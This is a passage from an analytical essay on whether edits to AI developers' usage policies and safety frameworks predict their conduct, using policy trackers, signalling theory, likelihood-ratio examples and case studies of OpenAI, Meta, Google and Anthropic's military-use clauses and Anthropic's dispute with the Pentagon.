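| ConductAtlas | Takes daily snapshots, compares clauses and assigns a severity label | 59 AI platforms and 9,467 provisions | Free archive, paid same-day alerts |

Open Terms Archive has the most transparent method, but its coverage has shrunk. Its earlier collection, begun as a research project at the Sciences Po law school in Paris, followed 141 documents from 48 generative AI services between September 2023 and December 2025. For most of those services, a lack of recorded edits after December 2025 may just mean that nobody was checking. The current collection also follows the English texts that apply in the European Union, which can differ from the American ones.

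People can catch an edit without noticing what matters in it. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) is a volunteer's note in Open Terms Archive on OpenAI's usage policy revision of 10 January 2024. Bai describes the new three-part structure and the rules for OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, even the ban on profanity in their names, but doesn't mention that the revision removed the ban on military use, the change that made it famous.

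Watchtower's staff are more likely to catch that kind of thing, because they read the edits with safety in mind. But as Zhu points out, the project doesn't define a measure or report how reliable its judgements are. Its entries are good leads for case studies, but calculating a base rate also requires the edits that nobody found interesting, including those after which nothing happened.

ConductAtlas is useful for finding candidate edits, which should be checked against a second copy. Its severity labels don't indicate how a company will behave. In autumn 2026 it gave a "high" rating to a change to xAI's terms whose summary began with the company's new name, and a "medium" rating to Anthropic's restructured usage policy, which no longer included the ban on voter targeting. Zhu used trackers only to locate possible versions, never as the sole evidence that one existed, which seems the right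 rule for forecasters too.

### Why announcements are not enough

Waiting for companies to announce their edits would be much easier than looking for them. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examines how well this works for YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. It classifies policy changes in the United States, mostly from August to December 2025, by how much notice the company gave, through which channel, and whether users could refuse.

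The study's annex describes 14 updates, seven of which came without advance notice. These include YouTube's removal of colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances and LinkedIn's ban on political ads, which appeared only in the policy text. LinkedIn didn't announce its change on using data for AI training even in the policy text. At the other extreme, Facebook gave 70 days' notice, by press release, email and in-app message, that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads.

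These numbers don't measure how often companies give notice, because the researchers picked examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure. They also called the study preliminary, and two of the 14 changes took effect outside the study period. The tables list YouTube's age-estimation update among those with at least 30 days' notice, but the dates given, 29 July and 13 August, are 15 days apart. With that error corrected, four updates had at least 30 days' notice, three had less, and seven had none. Still, the examples show that a forecaster who waited for announcements would learn of some edits only after they took effect.

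Archived copies of a policy page don't show whether the company emailed its users or showed them a notice in the app, so the study's researchers had to search news reports and discussion forums to find out. They suggest keeping test accounts to collect such messages. Until someone does that for AI developers, an edit that looks silent may be one that the company explained by email.

### Errors of detection and dating

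Even a complete set of captures can mislead if the page builds its text with scripts. A plain download of such a page may contain little besides a menu, and the 2018 study of privacy policies had to discard captures that yielded almost no text. Amos and colleagues used a crawler that runs scripts as a browser does, but a script in an archived page may fetch the current policy from the live website. The old capture would then display new text, and the edit would seem older than it is or disappear. To prevent this, their crawler blocked requests to live sites and abandoned any visit that led to a capture from another period.

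The Wayback Machine's "Changes" view shows two captures of a page side by side, with deletions in yellow on the left and additions in blue on the right. Paz and Gehrke warn in *How EDGI's Website Monitoring Team Uses an Open Source Tool* that the colours are right only if the older capture is on the left. Otherwise, a deleted safety commitment looks like an addition.

Some pages never reach the archive. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reported that 23 news organisations were among 241 sites blocking it, for fear that AI companies would train on the copies. The Internet Archive warns that every day of blocking leaves holes in the public record. When news sites block the archive, it is harder to verify what journalists wrote about an edit and when, though this does not remove AI developers' policies from the archive. A developer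 could also block the archive from its own policy pages.

Differences in language or format can also look like policy changes. The 2024 framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, is publicly available in English only as a summary page. Zhu compared this page with the full text of version 2.0 and recorded nine additions, but acknowledges that this count is too high. Some of the "new" commitments may have been in the fuller original. Comparisons should use either two translations of the same scope or the two originals.

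Withdrawn versions are a harder problem because a missing text can't be compared with its replacement. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog listing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected them, the first three were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March, and in June its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". That wording doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down, so without the old text an outsider can't tell whether the change weakened or strengthened the policy. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of what else changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving every version on the day it appears.

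Archives of public pages don't contain the exceptions that developers grant customers in private contracts. Testing models can fill part of this gap. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that repeatedly checks whether models refuse to write about each of more than 400 social issues. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and moderation service, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and found that shifts in refusals can reveal policy changes that companies haven't announced. But the method works only on models that researchers can query. A developer could give a defence ministry a less restricted version on a closed network without changing its policy page or its public model.

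## When a published policy is evidence of what a company will do

An edit's value as evidence depends largely on how much the old text constrained the company. If the company could have ignored a promise without consequences, it gains nothing by deleting it, and the deletion is weak evidence of its plans. Economists and political scientists have studied how much to believe such statements since the 1950s, mostly statements by job applicants and governments.

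### Words that cost nothing

A statement is cheap talk if its maker loses nothing by making it or abandoning it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. It shows that cheap talk can still inform the receiver, but the sender reveals only a range that contains the fact. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

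Suppose a company knows how risky its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A regulator wants its scrutiny to equal the risk, and the company wants scrutiny 0.1 below that. The regulator wouldn't believe an exact figure, because the company would understate it. But the company can credibly say "low" or "high" if the boundary between them is 0.7. The regulator then sets scrutiny at the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A company with a risk of exactly 0.7 wants scrutiny of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference. The company prefers to say "low" if its risk is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. If it wanted scrutiny 0.25 or more below the risk, no boundary would make its statement credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

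Charters and statements of principle come closest to talk that commits a company to nothing, but safety frameworks contain a lot of it too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. They concluded that vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict. A company that deletes a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards can do little that the promise didn't already allow.

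Customers have reason to believe a company's usage policy. They want to know which uses will get their accounts closed, and the company usually wants them to know. A critic who reads the same policy as a statement of the company's values has less reason to trust it.

### Signals that only some companies would pay for

A statement or act is better evidence if it costs some senders more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so doesn't study. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying,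 so does. The employer can then tell the groups apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

Expense alone is therefore not enough to show a company's motive. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected partners. Giving up sales to the public is better evidence of caution than a written promise of it. But a company might have made the same decision without being cautious if it was short of computing capacity or expected to earn nearly as much from the partners.

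The cost of a usage ban depends on who wants to buy. A ban on weapons work costs a company nothing if no defence ministry is interested, but if one is, the company loses a contract. Keeping the ban after turning down a buyer is a costly signal, and deleting it suggests that it has started to cost the company money. If criticism for deleting the ban would cost $3 million in lost goodwill, a company negotiating a $10 million contract would delete it, but one that values the extra freedom at $1 million would not. If the criticism would cost only $500,000, both would delete it, and the edit would not distinguish them.

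Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers are few and prominent, and they revise their policies repeatedly, so reputation should matter more for them.

### Promises that tie the maker's hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller now has to believe he won't go higher, because doing so would cost him over $21,000 in total. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this tying hands and distinguished it from sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which a government pays whatever happens next. A promise that ties hands penalises its maker only if they break it. CSET, a technology policy centre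 at Georgetown University, classes public commitments to test AI models as tying hands.

A safety framework is the AI policy that most resembles a hand-tying promise, but it is a fairly weak one by Schelling's tests. Reputation can only secure a promise if outsiders can see both the promise and whether its maker kept it. Any visible loophole, or room for judgement about when the promise applies, weakens it further. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors. Schelling's house buyer also needs a third party who will hold him to his bet, whereas a developer can release itself from its promise by publishing a new version of the framework.

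Some usage policies do even worse on the test of visibility, because outsiders can't see whether a customer on a classified network is following a published ban on surveillance. A company that could break the ban unobserved has little reason to attract attention by deleting it. If it deletes the ban anyway, it may expect the new business to become public.

Schelling also pointed out that companies can make credible promises because they can be sued, since nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't take to court. California's SB 53 makes safety frameworks slightly more credible in this way, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that deletes a commitment from its framework therefore avoids a possible penalty for breaking it, as well as possible embarrassment. Voluntary commitments to governments carry no such penalty, and the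 company can't edit them, so a change of course would show up as a missed deadline or an open withdrawal.

Breaking a published commitment may cause a company little embarrassment. Many AI companies' commitments are promises not to do something, and the closest experimental evidence is about presidents who promise to stay out of a war. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues described to 2,226 people an invented crisis in which one country invades another. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops lost support, but less than one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Citing new information reduced the loss in both cases, though by less for the broken promise to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, they found no loss of support for breaking that promise.

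Developers answer to customers, staff and regulators, who may be less forgiving than survey respondents. Still, a promise isn't very credible if a company can break it with little consequence. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) found in experiments that tying hands, or making a commitment that carries a penalty for backing down, made a signal more credible only when the penalty was high. If the penalty is low, a company might break its policy without bothering to edit it first.

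### From an edit to a probability

The likelihood ratio turns these judgements into a forecast. With A for the conduct and E for the edit:

- LR = P(E | A) / P(E | not A)
- odds of A after the edit = odds of A before the edit × LR

A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast where it was.

Suppose 1,000 companies have each promised an outside test of their next model and are now revising their frameworks. Within a year, 100 of them will release the model without the test, so the prior is 10 percent. If 95 percent of those 100 loosen something in the revision, and so do 90 percent of the other 900, then 95 + 810 = 905 companies make a loosening edit, and 95 of them will skip the test. Learning that a company made a loosening edit therefore raises the probability that it will skip the test from 10 to 10.5 percent.

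The invented 90 percent figure may be too low, since all twelve revisions that Zhu traced loosened something. Forecasters need to look at which commitment the company loosened. The table keeps the prior at 10 percent and varies the observation.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the company will skip the test | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
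| It loosens something | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| It deletes the promise of an outside test | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| It deletes that promise in a complete rewrite | 40% | 20% | 2 | 18% |
| It leaves that promise in place | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 6.6% |

The second row is much stronger evidence than the first because few companies would delete that promise without a reason connected to testing. A deletion is much weaker evidence when the company rewrites the whole policy, because many clauses then disappear for unrelated reasons. The last row shows that an unchanged text is only mildly reassuring if many companies break promises without editing them first. The forecast also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1 percent instead of 10, a ratio of 8 would give a forecast of 7.5 percent, so the company would still probably run the test.

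An unexplained edit should be somewhat stronger evidence of what a company will do than an explained one. *Justifying Dissent* models why people look for a rationale when they want to voice an unpopular opinion. If someone who opposes defunding the police cites a study on violent crime, listeners can less easily infer that the speaker is racially intolerant. Similarly, if a company drops a test and cites new research on how badly the test works, it may have had an innocent reason for the change.

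But silence about a weakening is too common to be strong evidence of a planned breach. Suppose companies make 10 of every 100 weakenings because they plan a breach. On Zhu's strict count, about 70 of the 100 are silent. Even if those include all 10 planned breaches, 60 of the other 90 weakenings (67 percent) are also silent, so the likelihood ratio for silence is at most 1.5. If only complete omissions count as silent, 33 of the 100 qualify and the ratio is at most about 4. An explanation that openly describes the plan is stronger evidence than silence under either definition.

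### Other reasons to delete a promise

A company may delete a promise because it plans to do what the promise forbids. It may also be tidying the text, following legal advice, responding to something it has learned, giving in to a government, or dropping a promise it no longer thinks it can keep. The more often companies edit policies for reasons unrelated to the forbidden conduct, the higher P(E | not A) is and the weaker the evidence an edit provides.

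Tidying is the easiest of these explanations to check, because the substance of the promise should still appear somewhere else. Legal advice is harder to rule out. Now that SB 53 penalises broken commitments, a lawyer might soften a promise that the company intends to keep. If that were the main reason for weakenings, they should have become more common after the law took effect in January 2026. Zhu found that weakenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in three revisions before that date and 72 percent in five after it. Eight revisions are too few to settle the question, and lawyers may have acted before the law took effect.

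When a company edits a policy because it has learned something, the edit can look the same as a loosening. Google DeepMind used to define one of its thresholds for AI-driven research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later changed the comparison to "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Its researchers may have found that they couldn't measure a doubling, or the company may have wanted more room to decide when it had crossed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish changelogs that explain the changes.

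Government pressure can lead a company to edit its policy even when it plans no contract. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over matters such as lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Another developer might delete a clause from its policy just to avoid similar treatment. But pressure could equally lead a company to delete the clause and then sign the contract, in which case the pressure is compatible with the explanation that the company edited its policy because it planned to do something the clause prohibited. Since the dispute was public, a forecaster should have accounted for it before seeing any edit.

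When a company deletes a promise because it now thinks the promise is unrealistic, how well the deletion predicts its next release depends on how soon the promise would have applied. Suppose the company promised to protect its models against the best state hackers before training any model above a certain capability level, and now believes it can't. If its next model will cross that threshold, the deletion is strong evidence that it will go ahead without the protection. If the threshold is years away, the deletion is weak evidence about the next release. The deletion doesn't cause the breach in either case, because the company would have broken the promise anyway.

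### Which edits go unannounced

Zhu compares two explanations of why companies leave some policy changes out of their own accounts of what changed. One is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what she found behind the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the deviations add up. On this explanation, the people who write a framework's changelog record the changes they intended and miss the rest, so weakenings should be no more likely to go unannounced than strengthenings.

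The other explanation is decoupling, which Zhu takes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. A decoupled organisation maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see while its actual work goes on separately. Such an organisation would publicise what it adds to its policies more than what it loosens.

Zhu concludes that decoupling better fits the pattern of unannounced changes, since companies announced a smaller share of the changes that weakened their policies than of those that strengthened them. On the strict count, they left 74 percent of removals unannounced. OpenAI, for example, dropped its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, but none of its twelve changelog entries mentions the change.

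However, companies also failed to announce 62 percent of the commitments they added, which is odd if they were trying to look good. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also nearly disappears on the lenient count. Structural secrecy probably explains most of the omissions, and decoupling probably explains why companies describe the changes that look bad so vaguely.

Neither explanation makes an unannounced edit a good predictor of what a company will do. Under structural secrecy, whoever wrote the changelog missed the change. Under decoupling, the company hides the change because it looks bad, whether or not new conduct will follow. Decoupling also weakens forecasts based on announced edits, because a company whose work is separate from its policy can act without editing the policy first.

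### If companies learn to mislead

The strongest objection to forecasting from edits is that companies will notice people doing it. They could delete sensitive clauses routinely so that an important deletion doesn't stand out. If companies that don't plan to skip the outside test deleted the promise in 30 percent of revisions rather than 5 percent, the likelihood ratio in the table would fall from 8 to 1.3, and the forecast from 47 to 13 percent. A company that does plan to skip the test could also leave the text unchanged and skip it under an exception.

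Signalling theory gives only limited reason to trust that companies will follow their published policies. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff, though he calls it a puzzle that this logic fails in some real cases. Slantchev showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that bluffing becomes possible when an action is expensive upfront and also makes backing down less attractive later, as mobilising an army does. Policy commitments can do both. A company that promises a test may have to build the facilities for it now, and will face criticism later if it skips the test.

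A better reply is that some ways of misleading carry larger penalties than others. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) adds a second kind of message to the cheap-talk model, one that carries a penalty if it is false. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. SB 53 penalizes false claims about following a framework, but its maximum penalty is small for the large developers it covers. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that lost trust or repeated violations make misleading more damaging to the company.

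A company that deletes the ban on weapons work from its usage policy to confuse forecasters also tells customers that it will take such work, and must then serve them or turn them away. Keeping the ban and quietly granting an exception is much easier. Companies that want to mislead are therefore more likely to leave a policy unchanged than to loosen it for show, so forecasters should be warier of a reassuring policy than of an alarming edit. If companies keep making a type of edit and their conduct doesn't change to match, forecasters should also lower the likelihood ratio they assign to that type of edit.

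## Does the edit come before the conduct? Military-use clauses

A policy edit can predict conduct only if it comes first. Military work is a good area for checking the order, because OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a public restriction on it since 2024, and defence deals can usually be dated.

An edit's lead is t(A) − t(E), where t(E) is the date of the edit and t(A) is the date of the conduct. An edit is leading if the conduct came more than a month after it, lagging if the conduct came more than a month before it, and coincident otherwise. The one-month margin is arbitrary, but it allows for companies that prepare a new policy and a press release together.

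A defence deal has several stages: the two sides start talks, sign a contract, put the model to use and eventually tell the public. One edit can therefore belong to more than one class. An edit made during the talks, for example, comes before the contract but after the decision to seek it. Outsiders usually know only the date of the signing or the announcement, so an edit can look like an early step when it came late in the company's planning.

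The conduct also has to be something the old text prohibited. If a company that already sells payroll software to an army deletes a ban on weapons work, its next payroll contract doesn't show that the deletion predicted the company's conduct.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped the blanket ban on military use and told users not to harm themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* publicized the change two days later. The remaining ban on weapons was, if anything, slightly wider, since the old text named only their development. An army could now use the models for logistics or procurement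 without breaking an express rule.

OpenAI's explanation changed within a week. The company first said the rewrite made the policy "clearer" and "more readable". After the article appeared, a spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The spokesperson wrote that one goal of the update was "the ability to have these discussions". Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said at Davos on 16 January that the DARPA work was already under way and that many people had thought the old ban ruled out such uses.

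DARPA had announced the project, its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were to supply models for the challenge, a competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws. OpenAI's edit came after that announcement. The old ban may have had little effect anyway. The Intercept found custom chatbots that US military staff seemed to be using for paperwork, and the year before, OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept's reporters whether it would enforce the ban.

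Bigger deals came later. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes military drones and sensors, on systems for stopping hostile drones. OpenAI said the work was defensive and fitted its policy. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. He dates OpenAI's original deal to July 2025, along with those of Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

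Suppose a forecaster had predicted, on the day of the edit, what OpenAI would do within a year. A prediction that it would partner with a weapons maker would have come true five weeks before the deadline. A prediction that it would win a Pentagon contract worth $100 million or more would have failed, because that contract came five months after the deadline. A forecaster who predicted only "military work soon" could have claimed success either way.

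The experts The Intercept consulted in January 2024 made comments that were close to forecasts and have held up fairly well. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons, narrowly defined. The Anduril partnership is a borderline case of such work. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the policy now emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Two years later OpenAI signed a contract that permits "all lawful purposes", but by then the Pentagon was demanding such wording from all its AI suppliers, which explains the similarity better than the 2024 text does.

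OpenAI's own statement was better evidence than the missing phrase. By 16 January the company had said publicly that it wanted national security work, and the deletion told anyone who had heard this little more. But OpenAI said it only after a reporter noticed the deletion and asked, so the edit was useful mainly because it prompted that question.

### Meta waives a ban and leaves the text alone

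Meta's Llama models are free to download, under a licence that prohibits uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite this prohibition. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Meta said American open models should become the global standard and serve the security of the United States and its allies. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta called that use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the model.

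The waiver gave the public no advance notice, since Scale AI launched Defense Llama, a version adapted for tasks such as planning military operations, the same day. Meta's announcement also described work that Lockheed Martin and Oracle had already begun. Adapting a model for military customers takes time, so Meta had presumably given its partners permission in private before it told the public.

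Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed the waiver, even afterwards. The licence terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, still banned military use, although Meta had invited it five months earlier. A reader who relied on those terms would have forecast no military use.

In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets for soldiers together. The ban in the Llama policy would never have stopped Meta from making military equipment, because the policy binds the model's users, not Meta. The earlier waiver was at most a sign that the company's attitude had changed.

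### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. One was weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google wrote the principles after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. Google promised in the same document to keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

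Google seemed to follow its pledge at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. But in December 2022 it accepted a place on JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion across four companies. Google had not changed its list of prohibited applications in between. It argued, reasonably, that general cloud services are not weapons, but it could have made the same argument in 2018.

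Google also worked for Israel's government under a cloud contract signed in 2021. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that, from the first weeks of the war in Gaza in late 2023, Google employees had worked to give Israel's military access to the company's AI tools.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

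Google's Pentagon contract for AI prototypes followed in July. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Biddle reports that in 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend its agreements with the AI companies to classified networks.

These deals do not settle whether the deletion was a warning. The stated aim of the contracts was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which could mean scheduling repairs or choosing targets. The 2018 list would have allowed scheduling repairs but probably not choosing targets. A forecaster who predicted more Pentagon business for Google was right, but Google had been winning such business for two years with the pledge in place. The contracts do not show that a prediction of weapons work was correct.

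### Anthropic writes exceptions instead

Anthropic never deleted a ban on military use. Its policy of 6 June 2024 prohibited, among other things, producing or designing weapons and tracking people without their consent through "battlefield management applications". The policy already contained the clause on tailored contracts for government customers. Later that month Anthropic described its first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

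In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The clause therefore came before the best-known deal, but perhaps not before all defence and intelligence use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dates the start of that use only to 2024, so it could have begun before June.

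The private terms then changed. By January 2026, according to the order, the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The clause on government contracts in the current public policy is still word for word the same as in the 2024 version, but the policy has a new sentence explaining that the rules do not categorically exclude any industry.

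Someone who read only the prohibitions would have badly misjudged Anthropic's conduct. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company's public policy banned battlefield management before he wrote this and still does.

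### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to give up all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two, the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had contained both from the start.

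On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the wording. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security or Claude as essential to it, which was contradictory. On 26 February he announced that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

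Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond military work.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the older statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a risk, a senior Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract.

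The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader statute from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the law covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product, and warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between agreeing and being designated.

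The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

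*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. Other parts of the government kept dealing with the company. The California order describes talks at the White House in April about Anthropic's Mythos model, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

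### Did Anthropic's written limits predict its refusal?

The two limits in the Pentagon terms predicted Anthropic's conduct well, and few written commitments by AI developers have been tested at such expense. Anthropic gave up other restrictions under pressure but kept these two, at a price much higher than the value of the contract, which was up to $200 million over two years. It told the appeals court that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled business.

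The public usage policy was a much worse predictor. It contained many more prohibitions, and someone who expected Anthropic to defend them all would have been wrong about most of them. Amodei's public statements were a better guide. In January 2026 he published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the same subject with The New York Times twelve days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Press reports had also described the negotiations. A forecaster who followed these sources could have known by late February which two limits mattered, without seeing the contract.

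The limits were also less rigid than the public quarrel suggests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials called to ask for them. Michael presented this as a demand for a veto over operations, but the judge found no evidence of such a demand beyond the usage restrictions. Michael's email of 4 March suggests the two sides might still have found wording they could both accept. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable to power them. He allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His refusal in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a more reliable model in 2029. The objection to mass surveillance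 rests on democratic values, so better models would not remove it.

Even a limit that Anthropic never gives up predicts only which contracts Anthropic will sign. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Bot Mutiny cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later gave an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as a reason for distrust, and said the existing contract clearly permitted the use. By then, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

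### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it had not done such work earlier because its safeguards were not ready. If that is true, the military ban it removed in 2024 was only one of the obstacles, which helps explain why more than two years passed between the edit and the deal.

OpenAI lists three red lines for the agreement. Two resemble Anthropic's, and the third concerns high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract wording is looser than the red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

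OpenAI responds that it has other protections. It supplies the models only through the cloud, under safeguards it runs itself, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. However, the passages OpenAI published cite only one rule in a dated version that would clearly fix its content, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

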